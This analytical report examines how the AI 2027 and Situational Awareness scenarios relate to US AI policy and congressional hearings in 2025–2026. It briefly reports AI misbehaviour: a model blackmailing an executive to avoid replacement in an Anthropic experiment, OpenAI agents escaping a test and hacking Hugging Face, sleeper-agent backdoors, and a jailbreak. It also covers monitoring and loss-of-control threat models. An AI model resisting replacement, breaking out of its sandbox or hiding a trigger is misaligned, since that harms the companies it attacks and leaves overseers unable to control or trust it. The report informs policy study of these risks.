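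Pope Leo did take up the subject in May 2026, when he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI and human dignity. It warned of "new forms of slavery", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. Vance told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" so far but that they sounded "very profound", OSV News reported. He added that moral principles stay the same while their application changes with the world. He didn't say what the encyclical should change in American policy.

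The question of slowing down came up again in September 2026, this time from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's AI division supported him. Vance rejected the idea, as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. On 14 September, the day President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026), Vance told reporters that the companies' request for regulation might be a "Trojan Horse". He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

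Later that week Vance was harsher on the *All-In* podcast. He compared the leading developers to Frankenstein and objected that their remedy was "a one-world governance structure". According to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he said anyone building such a thing should stop or, if it was too late for that, build defences and share them with the companies that needed protection from AI hacking tools. He said he had read everything Amodei had written in recent weeks, and that people he knew considered Amodei sincere.

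This is hard to reconcile with his answer in Rome, where he had understood why one country might not dare to stop while its rival carried on. Companies are in the same position, since Anthropic's competitors would carry on if it stopped alone. An agreement that bound all of them would remove the problem, but he ridiculed that kind of solution. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), a hostile commentary, concluded that he differed from Trump in tone but not in substance. That seems right, at least on slowing down, and it supports the pessimistic reading of what he had told Douthat.

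In other interviews that month he sounded uneasy about AI. He told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, and mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired model. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* contrasts these remarks with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres, and notes that he had earlier told Air Force Academy graduates that humans must make life-and-death decisions. He told the broadcaster Steve Deace that it worried him when companies announced that they had lost control of their tools (Blaze Media, *JD Vance to Steve Deace*, 2026). He wanted to hold them accountable and warned against letting them write the regulations for their own benefit.

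By the end of September he had dismissed the scenario's darker ending almost outright. He said AI would not become a Skynet that seized nuclear weapons and sent out killer robots, though the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). On 2 October the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that he had compared the excitement over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to COVID-19 (*Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026). He had been concerned about hacking since Rome, but by then he didn't need a scenario to justify that concern, because AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked into private companies.

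He did change his mind somewhat about work. At Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, he said that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to Argumenty i Fakty, in *Вэнс*. He said the technology might bring wide prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on what Americans chose. This was far from his earlier talk of well-rested truck drivers and closer to the view of Kokotajlo, who had told Douthat that ordinary people would lose their political power once the rich and the state no longer depended on their work. However, Vance did not credit anyone with the idea, and many people who have not read *AI 2027* also worry about inequality.

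In the same speech he said that superintelligence "will be just fine" as long as people control the robots. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as the White House now does. His most specific request to Congress was to protect free speech from AI. He had made a similar promise in Paris two months before *AI 2027* came out, so the request grew out of a concern he already had. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* nevertheless suggested that this was his first favourable stance on free speech in the AI era.

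Vance doesn't mention *AI 2027* or Kokotajlo in any of his later remarks quoted here, and in Rome he didn't connect the scenario to any policy. He plainly agrees with only one of the twelve requests made by Aschenbrenner, Marsh and the Plan A team, which is to keep the United States ahead of China, and he would probably have wanted that without either scenario.

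## Which scenario ideas appear in White House policy?

Between October 2024 and October 2026, two presidents issued documents on advanced AI, and several contain measures that Aschenbrenner, Marsh or Kokotajlo had asked for. The closest matches concern protecting AI companies from spies and staying ahead of China. None of the documents limits how fast a company may develop AI. No known record connects any of them to the scenarios or their authors, so every match below is graded as resemblance only. Some matches still suggest influence more strongly than others, and a few details of wording and timing count against it.

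### Biden's memorandum

President Biden gave the instruction to write the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) in an executive order of 30 October 2023, seven months before "Situational Awareness" came out. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, more than four months after the essay, so Aschenbrenner could have influenced its wording but not the decision to write it.

Biden's instructions bound federal agencies but not AI companies. His officials thought foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances and use them. They gave the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council's staff 90 days to recommend better ways of spotting such threats. The agencies also had 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. Aschenbrenner's request for secure labs had the same aim, but he wanted the companies to lock down their models,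 while Biden mostly told the government to watch for spies and offer help.

The officials' reasoning also partly matches the essay's. They wrote that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating", and they named better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger sets of training data. Aschenbrenner includes some of the same factors but, unlike the officials, he gives them a yearly rate and arrives at a date. The officials began the passage by saying that nobody can predict technological change with certainty.

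The most striking match is in the instructions on testing. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, with the companies' cooperation. The tests would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". AI that builds more capable AI drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and federal testers had orders to look for something close to it more than five months before the scenario came out. Researchers had worried about the same thing for decades, so the match is weak evidence that anyone had read Aschenbrenner.

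The memorandum goes against his forecast of a state-led AGI project. Biden wanted to support private developers and use what they built. He also made bringing in skilled foreigners a national security priority, whereas Harris and Harris worried about the number of Chinese nationals doing research at American labs.

### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm Steptoe describes it as a 28-page blueprint for maintaining American dominance in AI. It makes recommendations to federal agencies, and McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* calls the plan's goals nonbinding.

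The first aim of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) matches Aschenbrenner's wish to keep the United States ahead: "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". But the administration wanted private companies to get there by themselves, free of "bureaucratic red tape", which is close to the opposite of a government-led project. It proposed limiting federal AI funding for states whose rules might get in the way.

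Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists export controls among the plan's main tools against foreign adversaries, along with intellectual property protection and security screening. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported that the administration suggested location verification on advanced AI chips to keep exports from reaching the wrong users. Marsh's chip registry would also record where chips are, but he wants it to help verify a deal with China, while the administration wants to keep China from getting the chips. The same equipment might serve both purposes, so a later president who wanted a deal could build on it. But location verification would not record who owns each chip, as a registry would, and the plan did not require anyone to install it.

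The administration went against both camps on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It wanted more American ones because they might become the standard in business and research around the world. Aschenbrenner wants model weights kept from foreign states, and Kokotajlo favours openness about nearly everything except the weights. The administration left each developer to decide whether to release its weights, but anyone who had written the plan with either author's advice in mind would probably have noticed the conflict.

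The plan also acknowledges that technologists often can't explain why a frontier model produced a particular answer, which makes the model hard to trust when lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems. OpenBrain's safety team needs this sort of work in *AI 2027*, although such research isn't one of the twelve requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the research and thought many of the plan's provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus. If so, the drafters could have got these ideas from many other sources in Washington.

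The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, looks more like a state-led project. The order, as quoted in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A year earlier, the USCC had asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI, so the Mission can look like a response to that request.

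But Trump's order for the Mission directs the Energy Department to use AI to speed up science, and its passage about the Manhattan Project doesn't mention AGI. A simpler explanation for the comparison, also in the order, is that the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of the original Manhattan Project. The Mission gives work to the department and leaves the race to AGI with private companies, so it resembles the requested government AGI project mainly in rhetoric.

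### A review that companies can refuse

Executive Order 14409 is the nearest thing to federal oversight of frontier models in this period. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to set up a review that works roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
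2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on belongs in this category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

A company can decline all of this, and another clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The binding parts of the order apply to agencies, which must improve their own cyber defences, hire more specialists and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

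An earlier draft went further, proposing 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other tech leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The longer review was among his objections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. If these reports are right, the best evidence that outsiders influenced any of these documents is about people who wanted less oversight.

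None of the twelve requests asks for testing before release. The closest is Kokotajlo's demand that companies disclose how they train their models, but the order requires the government to keep what it learns confidential. The review would also come too late for the crisis in *AI 2027*, which begins while OpenBrain is still using Agent-4 internally. A company could use a model this way for months without planning a release, and the government would have no reason to examine it.

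The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies more ordinary gaps. Major developers might refuse to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order didn't define the covered models and provided no new money. The researchers also see a shift from safety, meaning aligning AI with human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. The test supports this view because it measures only hacking, while Biden's list had included autonomous behaviour and the automated development of other models.

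Trump's order invites developers to volunteer, whereas Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, placed requirements on them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, therefore overstated the similarity when it called the new order "a full circle". In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new reviews a step forward but said he wanted Congress to make them mandatory.

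### Help for labs that want it

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It contains the closest federal match to Aschenbrenner's request for secure labs. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop security partnerships with AI companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, stage mock attacks and strengthen the security of data centres. They are also to help defend against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

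Most of these are things Aschenbrenner or Gladstone AI would want. But the partnerships are only for "willing" companies. If lab executives knowingly put speed before security, as one of Gladstone's interviewees suspected, the least secure companies are the least likely to sign up. Marsh's worry about secrecy applies to these partnerships too.

Trump also told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and to start building a reserve of outside experts. Marsh had proposed special hiring powers for the same purpose. But Biden's memorandum had already told national security agencies to use every available power to make up their shortage of AI talent, so the idea was in federal policy before *AI 2027*.

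The memorandum doesn't create a state AGI project either. Agencies may develop their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable, but the main plan is to buy the best models from several companies and adopt them quickly. The government also wants contracts that stop suppliers from switching off or degrading systems that soldiers depend on. In *AI 2027*, the President also relies on a defence contract and leaves OpenBrain in private hands, but his concern is theft, whereas Trump's drafters wanted to protect the government from its suppliers.

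White House policy addresses one problem from the scenarios, loss of control, in a limited form. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is almost exactly what people lack after a loss of control. Agencies must prioritize research on controllability, subject to funding, to make AI dependable enough for military missions. The memorandum doesn't tell companies what to do if they find that a model can't be controlled.

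Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum, which had stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The change also ended Biden's instruction to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. The published texts of NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409 don't replace that test, though Trump also ordered a classified annex.

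### The suspension and the senators' complaint

A week later, on 12 June, the administration showed that it could stop a model without a licensing scheme. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to involve a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

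Democratic senators Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff gave this account in a letter to senior officials on 4 August. The Office of Senator Mark Warner published the full text in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators accepted that the government might have had good reasons to act. They objected that companies could not know the standards, that officials had settled the matter out of public view, and that Congress had not been kept informed about the use of powers it had delegated.

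Before the suspension, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that Executive Order 14409 placed no formal obligations on developers, but asked whether the government might use the early reviews to impose "soft mandates". The suspension went further than a soft mandate, since it rested on export control law. The clause against licensing offered Anthropic little protection, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, not the government's other powers.

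The senators asked the administration nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They asked how officials decide that a model is dangerous, which laws they rely on, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal. They also asked what legal basis officials have for telling a company, perhaps informally, to change a model or face export controls. Press and law firm accounts of the administration's autumn announcements mention no reply. The announcements did not set out standards for suspending a model or a way to appeal.

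The senators' complaint is mostly about China, and it is far from a request to slow down. They mention "misalignment in the models themselves" as a risk, and they cite the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's network. But they also say that this company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help, and that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. They fear that unpredictable controls will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. So even these critics of the administration defend clearer rules as a way to stay ahead, and they want Congress to write those rules into law.

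### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In its formal title, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives, it is a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised four layers of control:

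- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest

The Accord is a single page and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The government does not appoint the auditors, and the text sets no common method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Axios summed up the current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western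 Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

As written, the Accord addresses the danger in *AI 2027* more directly than Executive Order 14409 does, because it covers alignment as well as hacking and applies while a company is still training a model. If OpenBrain had signed it, the safety team's suspicions about Agent-4 would have gone to a committee of the board. But the Accord's four layers don't require a company to tell the government or the public about such suspicions, and they don't protect a whistleblower who does. A White House that relied on the Accord might learn of the problem only from a leak to a newspaper, as it does in the story.

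On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the new name does not mean the technology has changed. But it makes the scenarios' influence harder to trace. A federal document from late 2026 that mentions "super intelligence" may be about a customer service chatbot, so the phrase is no longer evidence that officials expect AI to surpass the best human experts.

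The Super Intelligence Force also has a misleading name. It is a task force of officials, not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains, so it isn't the government AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected. Trump announced it on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton, who has no background in the tech industry, argued for the Force on the grounds that "the risk of not being first is high".

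The Force will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend better responses, including ones that use existing government powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). This could lead to a proper system for reporting incidents. The Force's report is due 120 days after the announcement, around 1 February 2027, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet known whether it will propose any duties for companies.

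The Force has a slight connection to the scenarios through Vice President Vance, who had read *AI 2027* by May 2025. He has a seat on the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). There is no evidence that he helped shape its assignment, which concerns leadership and hacking more than loss of control.

On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases against foreign states that misuse AI, and advise on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", in the words of the founding memo quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

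### Talking to China

Both Marsh and the Plan A team want the US to talk to China. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue. Axios reported that the American side called it a "super intelligence" dialogue, and the US also announced a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

This partly matches Marsh's request for talks. A channel for incidents could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. But neither side would learn from it how many chips the other has or what it is training on them, which Marsh wants the two countries to verify. Trump also lowered expectations almost at once, saying on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Plan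 A depends on the two countries governing AI together.

### What the White House took up and what it left

The twelve requests compare with these documents as follows, as of early December 2026.

| Request | Closest federal measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the labs | Partnerships under NSPM-11 | Any duty on companies |
| 2. Stay ahead of China | Nearly every document | Nothing |
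| 3. State-led AGI project | Genesis Mission | AGI as the goal |
| 4. Joint select committee | None; Congress would create it | Everything |
| 5. AI experts in government | Hiring powers in NSPM-11 | Little |
| 6. Chip registry | Location checks in the Action Plan | Owners, and any duty to take part |
| 7. Equipment to restrict data centres | None | Everything |
| 8. Talks with China | AI dialogue and incident channel | Verification |
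| 9. Disclosure by companies | Confidential review; private audits | Publication |
| 10. Whistleblower protection | None | Everything |
| 11. Cap on research computing | None | Everything |
| 12. Deal to delay superintelligence | None | Everything |

The White House took up security and competition but not limits on development. Even the security measures are voluntary. Neither Biden nor Trump required every leading lab to defend itself against Chinese spies, although such a rule would have suited the race with China. Both presidents preferred steps that agencies could take themselves or that companies would accept. Trump's retreat from the May draft fits this explanation better than a preference for security, since longer testing by the NSA would have been a security measure.

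The suspension of Anthropic's models is the main exception. It was compulsory, and the company lost a great deal of business, at least for a few weeks. But the Commerce Department restricted who could use two finished models and did not limit the training of later ones.

Some of the blanks in the table are weak evidence that officials rejected the Plan A team's ideas. The team published its programme in July 2026, after Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11, so only the autumn documents could have responded to it. By then Trump was publicly dismissing calls to slow down. But the general idea of slowing down had been available since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and it does not appear in the published texts of June 2026.

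Most of the matches are in areas where officials already had their own reasons to act. They had wanted to beat China and stop its spies for years, and once models could hack, they had a new reason to want early access to them. A document would be stronger evidence of influence if it contained something peculiar to one of the scenarios, such as compulsory security for the labs or a check on AI that does AI research. The closest match is the test for automated model development in Biden's memorandum, but the memorandum is older than *AI 2027*, and Trump rescinded it a year after his Vice President said he had read the scenario.

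## What was said about the scenarios in congressional hearings?

Members of Congress discussed AGI or superintelligence on at least four occasions between June 2025 and September 2026. The first two were House hearings, and their official transcripts do not contain "Kokotajlo", "Aschenbrenner", "AI 2027" or "Situational Awareness". The third was an informal roundtable, and a press report of it mentions neither scenario. Kokotajlo testified at the fourth, in the Senate, but did not mention *AI 2027* in his opening statement.

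### Two races with China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out and five weeks after the *Times* published Vance's remark about reading it. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is mostly about beating China. The chairman, John Moolenaar, put AI at the centre of "a new Cold War".

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called this army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be on the market until "we know it is safe". He promised an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

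Besides the film, Krishnamoorthi cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI. Krishnamoorthi's rule about release would not address the crisis in *AI 2027*, which begins before any release, and Trump's later review has the same gap. Someone with the scenario in mind would probably have asked about models that a company uses but hasn't released.

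Mark Beall, head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, came closest to the scenarios of any witness. He had worked on AI at the Pentagon and co-founded Gladstone AI, which credited Aschenbrenner, in its study of a superintelligence project, with popularising the idea. Beall therefore probably knew of Aschenbrenner's essay, but he didn't cite it. He relied on Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners for his warnings, and he called the belief that AGI might come soon "the San Francisco consensus".

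Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was the commercial race with China, which he described as great power politics "played with new pieces". The other was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". Being ahead helps only in the commercial race, because if people can't control a superintelligence, it doesn't much matter which country built it.

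On this basis, Beall recommended that Congress set up a classified programme to test AI systems for the risk of loss of control and for their use as weapons. He also said that if very powerful, uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China about limits on superintelligence that both sides could verify. Marsh also wants talks and verification, but Beall, who did not ask anyone to slow down, would wait for signs of danger and keep competing with China in the meantime.

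### What the members asked

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised the idea that both scenarios depend on. He understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, perhaps in ways people couldn't control. He asked how the United States could use this while keeping China from doing the same, and what red line China must not cross.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said the danger starts once an AGI-level system can build its successors, and he called this "the very clear red line". Moran agreed at once, although he had asked about a line for China and Beall had described one for any developer, including American companies. Moran then compared the moment to America's rise as a superpower and repeated that the country had to win the race.

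Clark's remark about blackmail referred to an Anthropic experiment that several members had heard of. The company had given its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional firm and emails implying that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. He thought hidden problems in Chinese models were more dangerous.

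Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that developers could build such a "sleeper agent", which would seem harmless until a particular word or phrase triggered it. He estimated that one of his teams would need a month to check a single model for this, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

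Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He was thinking mainly of war and what America's adversaries might do. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, answered that the world was very far from an agreement like that because nobody knew how AI would develop. Beall suggested that such an agreement cover AI that upsets the nuclear balance, weapons that kill without human control, and superintelligence.

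Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its own systems. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. That scenario is quite close to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which a rogue AI is dangerous regardless of which country built it. Tokuda had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

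Two members compared the contest with China to the Manhattan Project. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with that project's "fierce urgency", and he expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the century's superpower. Aschenbrenner would agree with much of this, but Torres could more easily have drawn on the USCC, which had made its own Manhattan Project proposal to Congress seven months earlier. When Torres asked Clark about the comparison, Clark called it partly misleading because private companies had built the leading models. But he thought the government should make sure the energy and computing power for the most sensitive systems stayed in the United States. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation, but he meant a partnership with private industry.

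Clark was also the only person to say "2027". In line with Anthropic's forecast, he expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027, and he thought the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power in 2027. A member who was worried about 2027 after the hearing could have got the date from Anthropic without having heard of either scenario.

Observers disagreed about how much the hearing showed. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, found in the members "a level of situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable months before. Nobody used that phrase at the hearing. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found some of the questions excellent but thought most of the talk was rhetoric that took the importance of winning for granted. The transcript fits his description better. Of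 the fourteen members who questioned the witnesses, only four (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) raised the possibility that AI might act against the people who control it.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell" out of many of his colleagues, but he asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark compared AI safety to airbags, which help sell cars. Mahnken said that it could certainly slow the country down, and that he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

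### Kurzweil and I. J. Good

On 17 September 2025, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the future of AI. Its chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened by saying that some experts expected AGI or "the singularity" within a few years, while others thought it was decades away or impossible. She used the two terms almost interchangeably. The singularity usually means the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows.

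According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the only speaker who said "2027" was Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He was quoting the date that Clark had given in June. The forecast had passed from a company to one committee and then, through Hammond, to a second, and neither scenario had played any visible part.

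Hammond's testimony otherwise has much in common with *AI 2027*. He saw "glimmers" of a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build their successors. He expected at least a sudden leap in what the leading models could do once AI systems were better at AI research than the best people, though shortages of computing power, data or energy might limit it. He also extrapolated from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. GPT-5 could complete tasks that take an engineer about two hours and 17 minutes, and the length of task that models could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Two more doublings would bring it to just over nine hours, so he expected that in eight to 14 months agents would be able to do a full day's work. A year later, METR's president told the Senate that agents could do tasks that take experts days.

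When Mace asked when AI would create its own AI, Hammond cited a 1999 book he had read as a boy by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029. He thought current trends supported that prediction. He called 2026, which Mace attributed to Elon Musk, "a pretty aggressive expectation". A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, mistakenly told Hammond that 2026 was Hammond's own prediction. Members who repeat a date may therefore not know where it came from.

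When Mace asked Hammond for his biggest concern, he said that people might lose control of AI systems or of how widely dangerous abilities spread. She took this as a warning about hackers, and they then discussed power grids and medical records. Hammond advised Congress to monitor the leading models, fund research on controlling and understanding them, and keep advanced chips out of China. He noted that Trump's AI Action Plan already included the research among its priorities.

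Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, went back further than Kurzweil and read out a passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Burlison finished with Good's conclusion that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make. He left out the condition at the end of Good's sentence, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

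Burlison didn't sound alarmed. He compared AI to the tractor, which had let one farmer do the work of many, and said there would always be a need for the individual. This view is hard to reconcile with the passage he had just read, because Good's machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity. His choice of text shows that a congressman could raise the central idea of *AI 2027* in a hearing by quoting a source about 60 years old.

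Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told the subcommittee that she was much more sceptical about AGI and existential threats, because "we just do not know enough". She wanted Congress to deal with fraud, bias and privacy. Members asked far more about jobs, electricity and Chinese access to chips than about superintelligence, so her priorities were closer to theirs than Hammond's were.

### The roundtable of April 2026

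By the following spring some lawmakers sounded much more worried. On 16 April 2026 another Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report that Rep. Dave Min's office published, is not a transcript, so it may omit a passing mention of either scenario.

Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for what AI would do to its members' constituents. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, had no faith that it would adopt sensible safeguards. He imagined looking back in ten years with the house on fire. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who had asked mostly about jobs and Taiwan at the September hearing, now asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

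Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Beall, who was there again, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored the main national security concerns.

Anthropic had just announced Mythos, which it was offering only to selected customers because the model seemed able to break into banks and government agencies. The report gives this as a reason for the members' anxiety, a more immediate one than a story published a year earlier. Many of the other questions had little to do with superintelligence and concerned sexual deepfakes, federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data, and AI's energy use.

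### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. In September 2026 he opened an investigation into OpenAI because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions. In the parts of the letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Hawley also cited three Anthropic researchers who thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He didn't mention the scenarios in those parts.

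Hawley held his hearing on 30 September. Its title, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's page for *Rogue AI* (2026), was "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said that it had received the invitation only the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of other meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, was one of five witnesses. His appearance is documented contact with legislators and suggests that Hawley's office knew of his work, but it doesn't show that Hawley had read the scenario.

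Kokotajlo (2026) published his five-minute statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, two days later. In it, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards superintelligence and plan to get there by automating AI research. He said that AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and that they are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He gave about a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028. In *AI 2027*, AI has made research about 50 times faster by September 2027, more than a year before the date in his Senate estimate.

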